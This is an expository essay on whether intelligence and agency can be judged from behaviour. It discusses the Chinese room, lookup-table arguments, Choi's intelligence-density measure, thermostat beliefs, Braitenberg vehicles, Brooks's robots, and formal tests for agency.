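In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a large rulebook. People pass him messages in Chinese, which he cannot read, and he follows the book's rules to write replies in Chinese. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Some critics answered that the system of man and book understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

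Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, objects that whether Searle would learn Chinese by memorising the book depends on what the book contains. A thorough Chinese–English grammar and dictionary would teach him Chinese, so his argument needs a book that produces good replies without teaching him the language. Since nobody knows what a complete rulebook for Chinese would contain, Levesque replaces the conversation with arithmetic. A person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the total.

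Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, with a total printed at the end of every path. Someone who follows this book is looking up totals rather than adding, and Levesque thinks the same would be true of someone who had memorised it. But the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. A version with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the limit of what engineers could build in 2009, would be useless because the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

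Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a table of the sums of single digits, with 100 entries, and these instructions:

1. To add two digits, look up their sum in the table.
2. To add a digit to a longer number, use step 1 on the last digits and carry if necessary.
3. To add up a column of twenty digits, use step 2 on each digit in turn.
4. Begin with the right-hand column. Write down the last digit of its total, carry the rest to the next column, and continue to the left.

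Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learnt to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the symbols stand for numbers.

Book B stores answers too, so neither storing answers nor the size of the table can be what separates the two books. Levesque imagines a Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person works through the list by using the device repeatedly and handling the carries himself. This is the school method of addition with ten billion "digits" instead of ten. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, however, he would use the device once, and Levesque would deny that he knew how to add.

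The device is the same in both cases, but the longer procedure shows how to handle the next case, while a single lookup does not. With one more page of instructions, Book B would work for lists of any length and numbers of any size. Levesque admits that its reader strictly knows only how to add twenty ten-digit numbers, and that calling this "addition" is a courtesy. People call it addition anyway because the method needs so little change to become general.

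Levesque concludes that fakery works only for simple behaviour. When there are too many sums to store, a person has to break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and doing this is adding. He thinks an unrestricted conversation in Chinese would be even harder to fake. The argument is convincing for sums because people know what adding consists of, but they have no similar account of conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that ruling out lookup does not rule out other ways of merely simulating intelligence.

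### How long a table could talk

Block considered adding a size limit to the definition that his conversation table was meant to refute. He objected that a behavioural test could not check such a limit, because it concerns the inside of the machine. Shieber argues in *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) that a conversation can check it.

Shieber's "compact conception" counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A table of stored answers would need exponential storage. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of conversations the table must cover roughly doubles with each additional character.

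Physics limits how far this doubling can go. Shieber supposes that the universe stores one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the smallest length with a clear physical meaning. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is more than 10²⁰⁰, no table could cover all conversations of 670 characters. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

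A small table might still happen to contain the particular conversation that a judge chooses. Shieber therefore treats the test as a random sample. Suppose that a machine can cope with at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it copes with more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than

e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge never has a proof, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by testing the machine again.

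The calculation supporting Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the longest possible test in seconds as

t = log₂(αr³) / β,

where r is the radius of the memory, α is how densely it stores bits, and β is the rate of conversation, about 17 bits per second. A memory the size of the universe could last about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. The machine also has to fetch its replies, and no signal can travel faster than light, so the distant parts of a huge memory are useless. This brings the limit down to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

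Shieber claims only that Block's table gives no practical reason to doubt that whatever passes the Turing test is intelligent. He grants that the table is logically possible, so a definition such as Greer's still has to deal with it.

### Compression and the rate of growth

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, would require a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, as well as answer questions about it, to pass the test. They call this extension "non-behavioural" in the title of a 1998 version, so they accept that behaviour alone is not enough.

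Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes instead to measure how far a machine can compress a standard collection of text. A good compressor gives shorter codes to likelier passages, so it has to predict what people will write. The result is a number that does not depend on a judge. Mahoney points out that a machine can win Turing's game merely because the judge has a poor idea of how people answer questions.

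A difference in size could matter to what intelligence is, though this may seem odd. Computer scientists make an important distinction between polynomial growth, such as n², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Better hardware can cope with polynomial growth but soon fails with exponential growth. This distinction is also more useful here than the one between finite and infinite, because Block's table is finite. And it does not depend on engineering details, as the difference between a program of 800 bits and one of 900 might.

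The rate of growth also affects what people count as knowledge. The number 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 is a prime with nearly 13 million digits. Mathematicians say they know this prime, because a short program can quickly write out its digits. Another short program would eventually find the next prime by testing each larger number in turn, but nobody would say they therefore know the next prime. They have no fast method guaranteed to find it, and a short rule is not much use as knowledge if applying it takes too long.

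### Choi's measure of intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes compactness the whole of the definition. The *intelligence density* of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S).

C is the system's description length, the number of bits needed to write down its program and data. N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. The examples use base-2 logarithms.

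Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to give a shorter description of the other. Let K(o) be the length of the shortest program that prints the output o, and K(o | o′) the length of the shortest program that prints o when it already has o′. Then o and o′ are independent if

K(o | o′) ≈ K(o) and K(o′ | o) ≈ K(o′).

A river runs downhill on every slope, and its flow at 31° is easy to predict from its flow at 30°. Choi therefore counts it as having about one independent output. Since log 1 = 0, its density is about zero. A rock also scores zero, although it counts as intelligent under the conformity definition.

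Choi cares more about how density changes as the task grows than about the density at any one size. Let n be the size of the domain, such as the number of digits in the numbers to be multiplied. A system "knows" the domain if N grows without limit as n increases while C stays fixed, so that its density also grows without limit. It "memorises" if it has to store more to answer more.

| System | log₂ N | C, in bits | Density | As the domain grows |
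|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate | 1 | About 4 | 0.25 | The domain is fixed |
| Table of m entries of b bits | log₂ m | mb | log₂(m) / (mb) | Falls towards zero |
| Circuit for adding two n-bit numbers | 2n | Proportional to n | Constant | Stays the same |
| Program for multiplying two n-digit numbers | About 6.6n | About 800 | About 6.6n / 800 | Grows without limit |

A logic gate combines two bits into one, so it has two possible outputs, and log₂ 2 = 1. An adding circuit needs about twice as many gates for numbers twice as long. Doubling the length therefore doubles both log₂ N and C, so the density does not change. Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition.

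A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits, which gives a density of log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. If the table covers the numbers up to 99, it has 10,000 entries, and at 7 bits each the density falls to about 0.0002. (Choi prints 0.00005, which does not follow from the formula, and the larger products would really need 14 bits. The density falls in any case.)

The multiplication program keeps the small table and adds about 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, and log₂ 10²ⁿ is about 6.6n. The program's density is therefore about 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 8.3 for 1,000-digit numbers. It first exceeds the logic gate's density at 31 digits.

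Choi also applies the formula to a version of Block's table that stores a reply to every possible 100-word conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations, and each reply takes about 1,300 bits. Log₂ N is also about 1,300, so the two cancel and the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The density is so low because the table needs a separate entry for each reply. Choi adds that such a table would fail on questions that combine subjects in ways it had not stored, but this point is weaker because Block's table omits no possible conversation.

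If Choi is right, a hard-coded system can still know something. The programmer wrote every line of the multiplication program, and experience never changes it, but it still generalises because it can multiply numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. A memory chip that holds a trillion products cannot do this, no matter how large it is. Choi deliberately leaves aside whether a programmer, training or evolution produced the rule. The cash machine's if-then-else statement falls short because it has only two outputs, so its density stays at 1/C.

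### What counts as part of the system

A pocket calculator is an awkward case for this definition. If it multiplies by the school method, one digit at a time, but has room for only eight digits in each number, it can handle at most 10¹⁶ pairs. N therefore cannot grow without limit, so on a strict reading the calculator does not know multiplication. Neither does any actual computer, since every computer has a finite memory.

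Choi could reply that the room for digits is only working space, like scrap paper. He leaves working space out of C, and gives the example of a man who can add only single digits. With enough paper, the man can multiply numbers of any length by repeated addition. Without it, he soon fails, although he still knows the rules. If the calculator's registers are its scrap paper, it knows multiplication, because the same program would work with longer registers. But Choi also says that a system includes everything that contributes to its output, which should include the registers. Levesque's courtesy seems to handle the case better, since the calculator has a general method and small changes would let it deal with larger numbers.

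The adding circuit has a better claim to know addition than Choi allows. One common design is a row of identical units, each of which passes its carry to the next. A short instruction, "join n of these units in a row", describes the circuit for every n. If C is the length of that instruction, C hardly grows as n increases, so the density rises without limit. Choi gets a constant density only by counting every gate.

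Tables raise the same problem. A short program can print a multiplication table of any size, so the table's shortest description is about as short as that program. McDermott's table, which a compiler produces from a model of Aunt Bertha's mind, would have a description hardly longer than the model. To call these tables memorisers, Choi has to measure what they physically store, yet he uses shortest descriptions to decide whether two outputs are independent. There may be a good reason to treat the two cases differently, since a machine has to use the memory it has and not the shortest program that could have filled it. But then the measure depends on how the machine is built as well as on what it computes.

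### Counting the outputs

No program can calculate K for every string, so nobody can apply the definition of independence exactly. Choi replies that exact values are unnecessary if one can prove how fast the count grows. This is reasonable for arithmetic, because two long products that come from unrelated numbers usually share little information, even if the same short program produced both.

However, the worked examples do not all count the same thing. The logic gate example counts the gate's two outputs, not its four possible inputs. The multiplication example counts every pair of inputs, although many pairs give the same output, as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 do, and the 100 pairs of single digits have only 37 different products. Choi also says that 756 × 90 and 756 × 91 are not independent, since a single addition turns one result into the other, but the formula counts both. Correcting these counts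 would change some of the densities but not which ones grow.

Choi's summary of the results contains a mistake that would matter more if it were part of the definition. It lists log₂ N for a lookup table as growing in proportion to the number of entries. C grows at the same rate, so the density would stay constant and the table would belong with the adding circuit. The formula in the main text gives log₂ m instead, which grows much more slowly, so the density falls to zero.

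A program that answers yes or no raises a deeper problem. Suppose a program can tell whether any number is prime. It has only two outputs, however long the number is, so its density never rises and it does not count as "knowing" which numbers are prime. If the same program takes a list of k numbers and prints a list of k answers, it can print about 2ᵏ different lists, so its density grows without limit as k increases. But it still tests each number the same way, and it would be strange if receiving the numbers in batches turned a program that merely computes into one that knows.

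Distinct answers are harder to count in conversation than in arithmetic. Someone who calls a dog "lovely" and then "adorable" may have said one thing or two. Choi thinks a poet might hear a difference where others hear repetition, and that a perfect judge would settle this by finding the shortest descriptions. Actual judges can only approximate this, so a program that endlessly rephrased its answers might get too much credit.

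### Short programs that do too little, or take too long

Choi's measure leaves out running time. A very short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. It would work for a board of any size, so it would "know" chess in Choi's sense, but the universe would end before it made its first move on an ordinary board. Choi recognises that people store results to save time. Someone who has memorised the multiplication table answers much faster than someone who works out 3 × 4 by repeated addition, but has a longer description length and so a lower density.

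Chess endgames illustrate the trade-off between storing answers and computing them. There are only about 250,000 ways to place two kings and a rook on a chessboard, so a table of the best moves easily fits on a chip. A program can instead store almost nothing and search through the possible moves every time. A human player relies on a few ideas, such as using the rook to trap the opposing king in a shrinking part of the board. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino analyse this trade-off between time and memory using Donald Michie's idea of a "human window", the range of methods that demand neither too much memory nor too much calculation for a person. They suggest that the idea offers a hint of what a machine's representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought. If so, a program that stores almost nothing may be as unlike human thought as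 one that looks up every move in a table.

The definition of density also does not mention correctness. If a system generalises but gives wrong answers, Choi describes it as badly calibrated, not unintelligent. He accepts that a truly random source technically satisfies the criterion, since its outputs are independent and their number grows without limit. Greer's random-word machine would therefore "know" its domain if its words were truly random. (A pseudo-random number generator fails, because each number determines the next.) Choi relies on a separate correctness condition to deal with such cases.

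One could combine the two definitions and require a system both to behave correctly by its model and to have a density that grows without limit. This would exclude rocks, lookup tables, the random-word machine and the if-then-else statement, but it would count as intelligent a program that only prints back whatever anyone types. That program is always correct, and its code may take only a few dozen bits. For inputs of n digits it has 10ⁿ possible outputs, so log₂ N is about 3.3n, and its density grows without limit as n increases. With a code of 40 bits, its density is about ten times that of the multiplication program.

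Choi would not infer that the copying program is more intelligent than the multiplication program, since he uses growth to decide whether a system knows something and density to measure its efficiency. A human brain, with roughly 10¹⁴ bits in its synapses, has a low density in any single domain, which he regards as the tradeoff for being able to do many different things. A program that can do only one thing makes no such tradeoff, and it can meet the criterion for knowing even if it only repeats its input, an undemanding task that requires nothing new for any of the infinitely many inputs it accepts.

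## Are thermostats and simple robots intelligent?

A thermostat makes much the same comparison as an if-then-else statement, but the result affects what it measures next. It switches the heating on or off according to the room's temperature, and the heating changes that temperature. Because of this feedback loop, people easily start saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer or thinks it is too cold.

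### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, defends ascribing beliefs to thermostats, partly, he admits, as a provocation. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credits it with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gives it the goal that the room should be OK. He gives it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. It does not have to understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to the language of the people who describe it.

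McCarthy considers it *legitimate* to credit a machine with a belief if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so is *useful* if it helps people understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. He considers it legitimate to credit a thermostat with beliefs but not very useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. A small advantage is that the same beliefs fit many kinds of thermostat, whether a strip of metal or a chip measures the temperature. He would also say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows the room is too cold, since this may help a repairer find the fault.

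Talk of beliefs is more helpful with a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it won't run someone's program, an engineer might ask whether it believes that the user has used up his quota or has just had a turn. She can often test these guesses without knowing much about the code.

McCarthy sets criteria for ascribing beliefs to machines. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. A good choice of B gives the machine beliefs that are fairly consistent, change sensibly with new information, and make its behaviour look like a reasonable way of pursuing its goals. If two choices explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. A stone does nothing that needs explaining, so the best choice gives it no beliefs. McCarthy also finds it hard to credit cars with beliefs, although they are more complicated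 than thermostats.

### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thinks that attributing beliefs to thermostats would ruin the study of the mind. He says this study starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so any theory that denies this is false. When we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he thinks we are using a metaphor, which comes naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and he sees no prospect of a "hunk of metal on the wall" having such beliefs. If thermostats had beliefs, he argues, the mind would be everywhere, and a theory of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

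McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never said all machinery has beliefs. He held that thermostats sometimes do, but that telephones and light switches don't, because nobody's knowledge of them is best expressed that way. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, we make good use of concepts the child already has. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which a theory of numbers includes even though nobody would have invented a number system just to count empty sets and sets with one member.

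Searle admits that he asserts his starting point without argument, and McCarthy's rule about economy prevents the mind from being everywhere. The candle example shows that a thermostat can be wrong much as a belief can be false. It does not show that a thermostat can be hesitant or dogmatic about the temperature, and McCarthy never claimed that it could.

The complaint that intelligence would be nearly everywhere applies much better to Greer's conformity definition, which counts a telephone, a light switch, a liver or a rock as intelligent if it does what it should.

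### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes belief a matter of successful prediction. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works it out from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, as follows:

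1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to perceive.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose.
3. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

Most people predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational player that wants to win, without thinking about its circuits. They expect it to leave a knight alone if taking the knight would mean losing a rook. In Dennett's view, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

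Dennett himself raises an obvious difficulty. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, just as Greer's rock stays on the bed of the lake. Dennett answers that the strategy gives us no new predictive power here, since we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit.

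An engineer can also predict a thermostat without using the intentional stance. If that disqualified the thermostat, it might disqualify people too. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything a stockbroker does by calculating the movements of particles. He argues that they would still miss something real. The broker could have placed the same order with countless different movements of the fingers or voice, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians could compute each one without noticing what they had in common. So whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though observers can choose whether to adopt it.

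The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses a similar idea to distinguish animals from thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly these cases. "It wants food" therefore groups cases that physiology does not. A thermostat closes its switch for the same mechanical reason every time, so the mechanism already groups all the cases that "it wants the room to be warmer" would cover. McCarthy could reply that the description also groups thermostats that work differently, but that is a fact about thermostats as a class rather than about any individual thermostat.

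Dennett himself calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. Even "the room is too cold" credits it with too much. Attached to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state means only that some A is too F. (Dretske would blame the lack of a learning history. Dennett blames the thermostat's meagre connections to the world.)

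Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can see people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition narrows the range of jobs the device could do, until it could hardly do anything except control a building's heating. Dennett would then say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. On this view, a thermostat becomes a believer by gaining more and richer connections to the world, not by gaining any single part.

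Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Sutton follows Dennett in holding that something has a goal if this is a useful way to understand it. The resident of a house will find it most useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the house at 20 °C, while a technician repairing it will find it more useful to think about its mechanism. By this definition, the thermostat has some intelligence, at least for the resident, but about as little as anything could, because its only computation is one comparison.

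### Carts that chase lamps

Some robots are hardly more complicated than a thermostat but look far more alive. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed a series of imaginary carts. One of them has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that wheel turns.

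Suppose that the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and that there is a lamp ahead and to the left:

1. The left sensor is nearer to the lamp, so it receives more light. It drives the right wheel at 6 centimetres per second, while the right sensor drives the left wheel at 4.
2. The cart moves forward at the average of the two speeds, 5 centimetres per second. Because the right wheel is faster, it also turns left, at (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees.
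3. As the cart turns towards the lamp, the two sensors receive more nearly equal light and the turn becomes gentler. When the cart faces the lamp, it drives straight.
4. The light gets brighter as the cart approaches, so both wheels speed up until it crashes into the lamp.

If someone nudges the cart off course or moves the lamp, the cart turns back towards the lamp and charges again. Braitenberg calls this cart aggressive. If the wires run straight instead of crossing, the cart turns away from the lamp and slows down once it reaches the dark, so it seems cowardly. If the wires run straight but light slows the motors, the cart approaches the lamp and comes to rest facing it, which he calls love. Braitenberg thought it was much easier to invent a machine than to guess from its behaviour how it works, because observers tend to imagine something more complicated than what is there.

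The intentional stance predicts the aggressive cart's behaviour quite well, but it fails when someone puts a sheet of glass between the cart and the lamp. Anyone who thinks the cart hates the lamp will expect it to look for a way round the glass. Instead, the cart drives into the glass and stays there with its wheels spinning. The wiring diagram predicts this as easily as it predicts that the cart will charge at the lamp when nothing is in the way.

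In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two robot tortoises in Bristol, Elmer and Elsie. Each had only two valves (the vacuum tubes that came before transistors) in place of nerve cells. A tortoise's light sensor turned with the wheel that steered it, so the tortoise scanned the room as it wandered. It headed for a moderate light and turned away from a very bright one. If its shell touched an obstacle, it pushed and turned until it was free. As its battery ran down, bright light stopped repelling it, so it would drive into a brightly lit hutch and recharge.

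Each tortoise also had a small lamp, which went out whenever the sensor detected a light. In front of a mirror, the tortoise detected the reflection of its lamp, and the lamp went out. The reflection then disappeared, so the lamp came on again, and the tortoise flickered and jigged about. Walter remarked that people might take this behavior in an animal as evidence of self-awareness, but the tortoise's circuit had no way to distinguish its own lamp from another lamp.

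McCarthy believed that a generally intelligent program would need a built-in general view of what the world is like. The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to show how much a robot could do without one. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that it is better for a robot to use the world as its own model, sensing it again whenever it needs information. He built robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors on its own. The lowest layer might keep the robot from bumping into things, the next might make it wander, and another might send it towards distant places it can see. No part of the robot builds a map or makes a plan.

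One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. The part that found cans drove the robot up to one but sent no signal to the arm. The arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The gripper closed when something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so it would also have closed on a can that somebody had put there.

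If we want to call collecting cans intelligent, Herbert is a problem for any definition that requires an intelligent system to plan with an inner model. Greer's definition avoids this problem because a model in his sense need not be inside the robot. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices reveal a world model if the agent can achieve many long sequences of goals. Herbert doesn't conflict with that proof because it had only one thing to do. Brooks hoped to reach human-level intelligence by adding more layers, but Herbert supports a more modest conclusion, that a robot can do a lot of useful things in a messy building without a map.

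### Correct parts, incorrect wholes

Herbert's parts worked well together with little communication, but this took careful design. McCarthy's own house shows how a system can go wrong while most of its parts behave properly. When it was once too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both thermostats were right, but a valve had stuck when a controller tried to turn off the hot water. McCarthy concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded.

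A whole can also go wrong when *every* part is correct. Suppose that a room has a heater and an air conditioner, each with its own controller, and let T be the temperature in degrees Celsius:

- The heating controller's specification is to run the heater exactly when T < 22.
- The cooling controller's specification is to run the air conditioner exactly when T > 20.

Suppose a heater and an air conditioner in the same room have separate controllers, each of which meets its specification, and both machines run at 21 °C. If the heater adds 2 kilowatts of heat and the air conditioner removes 2 kilowatts, the temperature stays at 21 °C and both machines keep running, which wastes electricity. The owner wants the room never to be heated and cooled at once, but neither controller's specification can include this requirement because it concerns both outputs together. An engineer can fix the system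 by changing the settings to 20 °C for the heater and 22 °C for the air conditioner.

Controllers inside a robot can also conflict. Suppose one drives the robot towards its charger when the battery is low, and another backs it away from anything closer than 30 centimetres. Unless the second controller makes an exception for the charger, the robot will shuttle back and forth in front of it until the battery is flat. Brooks dealt with such conflicts by letting one layer override another. Which layer overrides which depends on how they are connected, so testing each layer on its own would not reveal it.

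So if intelligence is correct behaviour, Greer is right that a robot may be only partially intelligent although each of its parts is wholly intelligent. A system can also behave correctly when its parts do not. The thermostat with the reversed wire would heat a house properly if the wire in the boiler were also reversed. Correct behaviour in the parts is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for correct behaviour in the whole. Greer does not explain why the intelligence of the parts should count towards the robot's at all.

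### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room argument is also about parts and wholes. He argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His example is a program by Roger Schank that answers questions about stories. If the program is told that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, it can answer that he did not eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story. It does this using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

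In the room, Searle has this information, the story and the questions as three batches of Chinese writing, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know what the batches are. He also reads stories in English and answers questions about them in the ordinary way. Someone outside would find both sets of answers equally good. But Searle understands only the English ones, and since he does everything the computer does, he concludes that the computer understands nothing. The computer's symbols have a *syntax*, meaning rules for arranging them, but no *semantics*, because they mean nothing to it.

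The systems reply is that the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese, although neither does alone. Greer's robot is the opposite case, because each of its parts fully has a quality that the whole robot has only partly. In general, it is not odd for a whole to have a quality that all its parts lack. For example, no single part of a car can carry a family.

Searle imagines memorising the rules and says that the system would then contain nothing that isn't in him. McCarthy thinks this overlooks how one process can run inside another. He calls the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if he meets whatever other conditions understanding requires. Similarly, a laptop can imitate an old games console. The console exists only as activity in the laptop, but it can run games that the laptop's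 own operating system cannot open.

Searle anticipated a version of this. He says that the two supposed subsystems are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if having the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can describe it as processing information. His point is that defenders of the reply need a reason other than the system's good answers to think that it understands, because whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. This is fair, but Searle also needs an independent reason to think that his own argument succeeds for the room. He argues that the system is part of the man and so cannot understand what he doesn't, and that argument fails for the laptop.

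Searle argues that putting the computer into a robot with a camera and moving arms would not give it understanding. If he did the computer's work inside the robot, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but he would not know this. He would just have more symbols to match. Dennett's improved thermostat depends on the opposite judgement, that such connections give a system's states their meaning. They disagree about whether meaning has to be available to something inside the system or lies in how the whole system fits its surroundings.

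Greer overstates Searle's position when he takes him to reject intelligence in anything but the human mind or a near-exact model of it. Searle writes that people are machines that think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might also have minds. He denies only that running a program can be enough. His argument is about understanding, so it refutes the conformity definition only if intelligence requires understanding. Greer could grant that the room understands nothing and still call it intelligent for its good answers, as he does with the memory chip.

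### Device or agent?

If good behaviour does not reveal understanding, it might at least reveal whether a system is an *agent*, which roughly means something that acts in pursuit of goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a calculation. A *device* description is a rule that links inputs to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it. Let M_d be the average probability that many possible device descriptions give to what the system actually did, and M_g the same for many possible goals. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

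P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle has a next move that depends on its last move and what is in front of it. Described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route. The table gives −ln M for each kind of description, so a lower number means a better explanation.

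| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

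Guessing each random move with a one-in-four chance of success would score 100 × ln 4, or about 139, so neither description of the random triangle is better than guessing. The triangle that turns at walls behaves much like a cheap robot vacuum cleaner. A one-line rule explains its path far better than a desire to avoid walls does.

The thermostat is a borderline case, because describing it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") takes about as many words as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo clearly counts as an agent. It only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Block's table of conversations would presumably count as an agent for the same reason, since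 the calculation depends only on what a system does.

### Whether it would have acted differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Discovering Agents*. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, but only by accident. They also point out that when a system has only one yes-or-no choice, as a thermostat does, its behaviour is too simple for one description to be much shorter than another.

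They propose that agents are systems that *would* adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If the pipe were wider, the rock would not grow. A mouse is different. In their example, it stands on ice between two squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

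0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that has had time to find out will start going left. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for detecting agents by making such changes and observing which parts of a system respond.

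Suppose someone alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still calls for heat when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. Braitenberg's cart also fails the test if someone swaps the plugs of its two motors. But if the thermostat's *designers* had known about the altered heater, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. This resembles the old idea that the clockmaker deserves the credit for a clock, but one can test this version by experiment.

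*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure because its result can change when the investigator adds certain variables to the diagram, even if both versions describe essentially the same situation. The paper proposes a continuous measure instead of a pass-or-fail test.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test could settle by itself whether a system is an agent. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to suit that goal. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

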